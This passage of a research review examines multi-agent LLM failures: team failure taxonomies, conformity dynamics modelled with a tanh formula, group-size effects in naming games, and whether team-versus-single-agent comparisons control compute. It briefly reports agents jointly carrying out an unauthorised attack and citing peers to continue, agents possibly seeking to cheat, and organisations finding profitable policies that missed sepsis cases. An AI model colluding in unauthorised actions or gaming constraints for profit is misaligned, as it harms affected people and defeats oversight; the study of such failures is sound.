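*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that Cemri and co-authors concluded that better models alone would not remove all these failures, because a badly designed organisation can fail even if its members are capable. The results with Opus 4.5 partly support this, since the better model nearly closed the ethics gap in two settings but left it unchanged in the third. But a collection of team failures cannot show that teams are worse than single agents, because single agents can also misunderstand a task or fail to check their work.

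The structure of a team may affect which failures are most likely. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found, in case studies of teams estimating probabilities, that agents who criticised one another's answers could suppress a correct minority view. In another case, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident estimate without checking that the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. These individual cases show that such failures occur, but not how often.

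The agents that Cemri and co-authors studied shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (October 2026) proposed a separate classification for agents that keep private information and serve different principals. Some earlier failures, such as losing a shared conversation history, do not arise between such agents. Other failures become more likely, such as an agent never discovering that another has the ability it needs, or a request changing scope as it passes between them. A health authority whose subagent hires a courier company's agent would face these problems even if its own organisation worked well.

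### Following the majority

Agents may also change their answers simply because other agents disagree with them. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested this with nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Most groups contained 50 copies of one model. At each step, the researchers picked one agent at random, told it what all the others supported, and asked which opinion it supported. The agents had no memory of earlier steps.

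Let m be the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the second. It is 1 if all support the first, 0 if the group is evenly split, and −1 if all support the second. De Marzo and colleagues found that nearly all the models' choices closely followed the formula

P(first opinion) = ½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here tanh is a smooth function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own preference for the first opinion. (This β has the opposite effect to the noise in the earlier choice formula, because a larger value makes choices more predictable.)

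A group stops changing, on average, when m = tanh[β(m + h)]. If h is positive, there is always a solution in which most agents support the first opinion. There may also be one in which most support the second, although they would prefer the first if the group were evenly split. At the point where this second solution disappears, the two sides of the equation have the same slope, so β(1 − m²) = 1. Substituting this back gives the largest preference that conformity can still overcome:

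h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. If β is 1 or less, conformity is too weak to trap the group.

In an invented example, a health authority has 50 subagents choosing between suppliers A and B, with β = 2 and h = 0.1 in favour of A. When the group is evenly split, each subagent picks A 60% of the time. But if 95% of them already support B, the next one picks A only 4% of the time, and the group settles with about 96% supporting B. The group would return to A by itself if h were above the limit h_c, which is about 0.27 and corresponds to picking A 74% of the time in an evenly split group.

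Whether a group became trapped in the less preferred opinion depended on the model and the pair of opinions. Groups of Gemma 3 27B always ended up preferring renewable energy to fossil fuels, even when nearly all the agents started out favouring fossil fuels. With "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", the same model chose the first from an even split but nearly always stayed with the second if 90% of agents started there. According to the fitted formula, groups could become trapped on more than 60% of opinion pairs with Gemma, 60% with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT. De Marzo and colleagues then started groups with 95% of agents holding the less preferred opinion, and the formula correctly distinguished the pairs on which groups stayed trapped from those on which they recovered.

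The researchers also added agents that never changed their opinion and later removed them. In one example, 35 of these stubborn agents permanently changed the opinion of a group of 50. Those 35 made up 41% of the combined group, although the researchers describe the number needed as small. In a real organisation, a faulty update could have a similar effect if it temporarily changed many agents at once. Even after the principal fixed those agents, the others might still hold the opinion the faulty agents had spread.

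"Misalignment" in this study means only that a group settled on an opinion its members would not have chosen from an even split. The agents had no evidence to discuss and nothing to lose by agreeing. An agent that can look up a supplier's safety record might rely less on the majority, although agents in the consultancy experiments ignored colleagues who gave them reasons.

Conformity may also matter outside such experiments. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI agents that jointly carried out an unauthorised attack in July 2026 cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue. Anderson cautions that the agents that found the group may already have been looking for a way to cheat, so we do not know how much the group changed their behaviour.

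### How group size changes the result

A test with five agents may not predict what fifty will do. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose points otherwise. Each agent remembers only its own recent rounds and is not told to seek agreement across the whole group.

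The researchers used four models (Phi-4, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1) and eleven pairs of words. To study large groups without calling a model for every choice, they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible short history, then ran the game using these probabilities. They checked that this gave nearly the same results as calling the models in smaller groups.

Playing the game could strengthen a preference, create one among neutral agents, or reverse one. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Individual agents' preferences between "her" and "his" were nearly the same across all four models, but groups of QwQ and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT and Llama agents settled on "his". So a principal could not have predicted a group's choice by questioning one member.

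In a small group, a few chance matches early on can decide which word everyone adopts. Chance matters less as the group grows, and the way agents respond to their recent experience determines the result. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents for one combination of model and words to about 10,000 for another.

Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London, reports that the study has since appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He also notes the researchers' caution that "misalignment" here means a mismatch between individual and group preferences, not a departure from human values. All the agents in each group used the same model, and neither word was a better answer than the other. A principal therefore has reason to test an organisation at the size it will have in use, but the study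 cannot show which size is safe.

### Whether the comparisons are fair

To measure the effect of organisation alone, an experiment should give the single agent and the organisation the same model, task and amount of computing.

| Study | Same model | Same task | Same computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | yes | yes | no |
| Kim, Gu and colleagues | yes, in the main comparison | yes | stated, but some figures conflict with this |
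| Cemri and co-authors | no single-agent comparison | no single-agent comparison | no single-agent comparison |
| De Marzo and colleagues | yes | yes | no |
| Flint and colleagues | yes | yes | no |

The lack of a control for computing budget matters least in the studies of conformity and group size, because they measure which option a group chooses, not how well it performs. It matters more for the ethics gap. Shen and colleagues gave the single coding agents extra iterations but did not equalise total computing. In the sepsis task, organisations tried a wider variety of methods, while single agents mostly used one simple kind of method. A single agent that had tried as many methods might also have found a cheaper policy that missed more sepsis cases, so some of the gap could come from a longer search for profitable solutions rather than from having several agents.

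Kim, Gu and colleagues state that they gave single agents and teams the same token budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) But they also report that single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time and hybrid teams 45.2%, with 67.7 and 13.6 successes per 1,000 tokens respectively. Taken at face value, these figures imply that hybrid teams used almost five times as many tokens as single agents. The comparison may therefore have favoured the teams, which would make their planning results even worse and their gains in financial analysis less impressive.

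Anderson describes a separate experiment at Anthropic that did adjust for the number of tokens. A coordinated group of agents found about as many security flaws in software as agents working separately on different parts of the code. When work divides this easily into separate parts, much of an organisation's apparent advantage may come from the extra computing. A principal can check this for its own tasks by giving a single agent as many tokens as the organisation would use, and scoring both on how well they meet the constraints as well as the goal.
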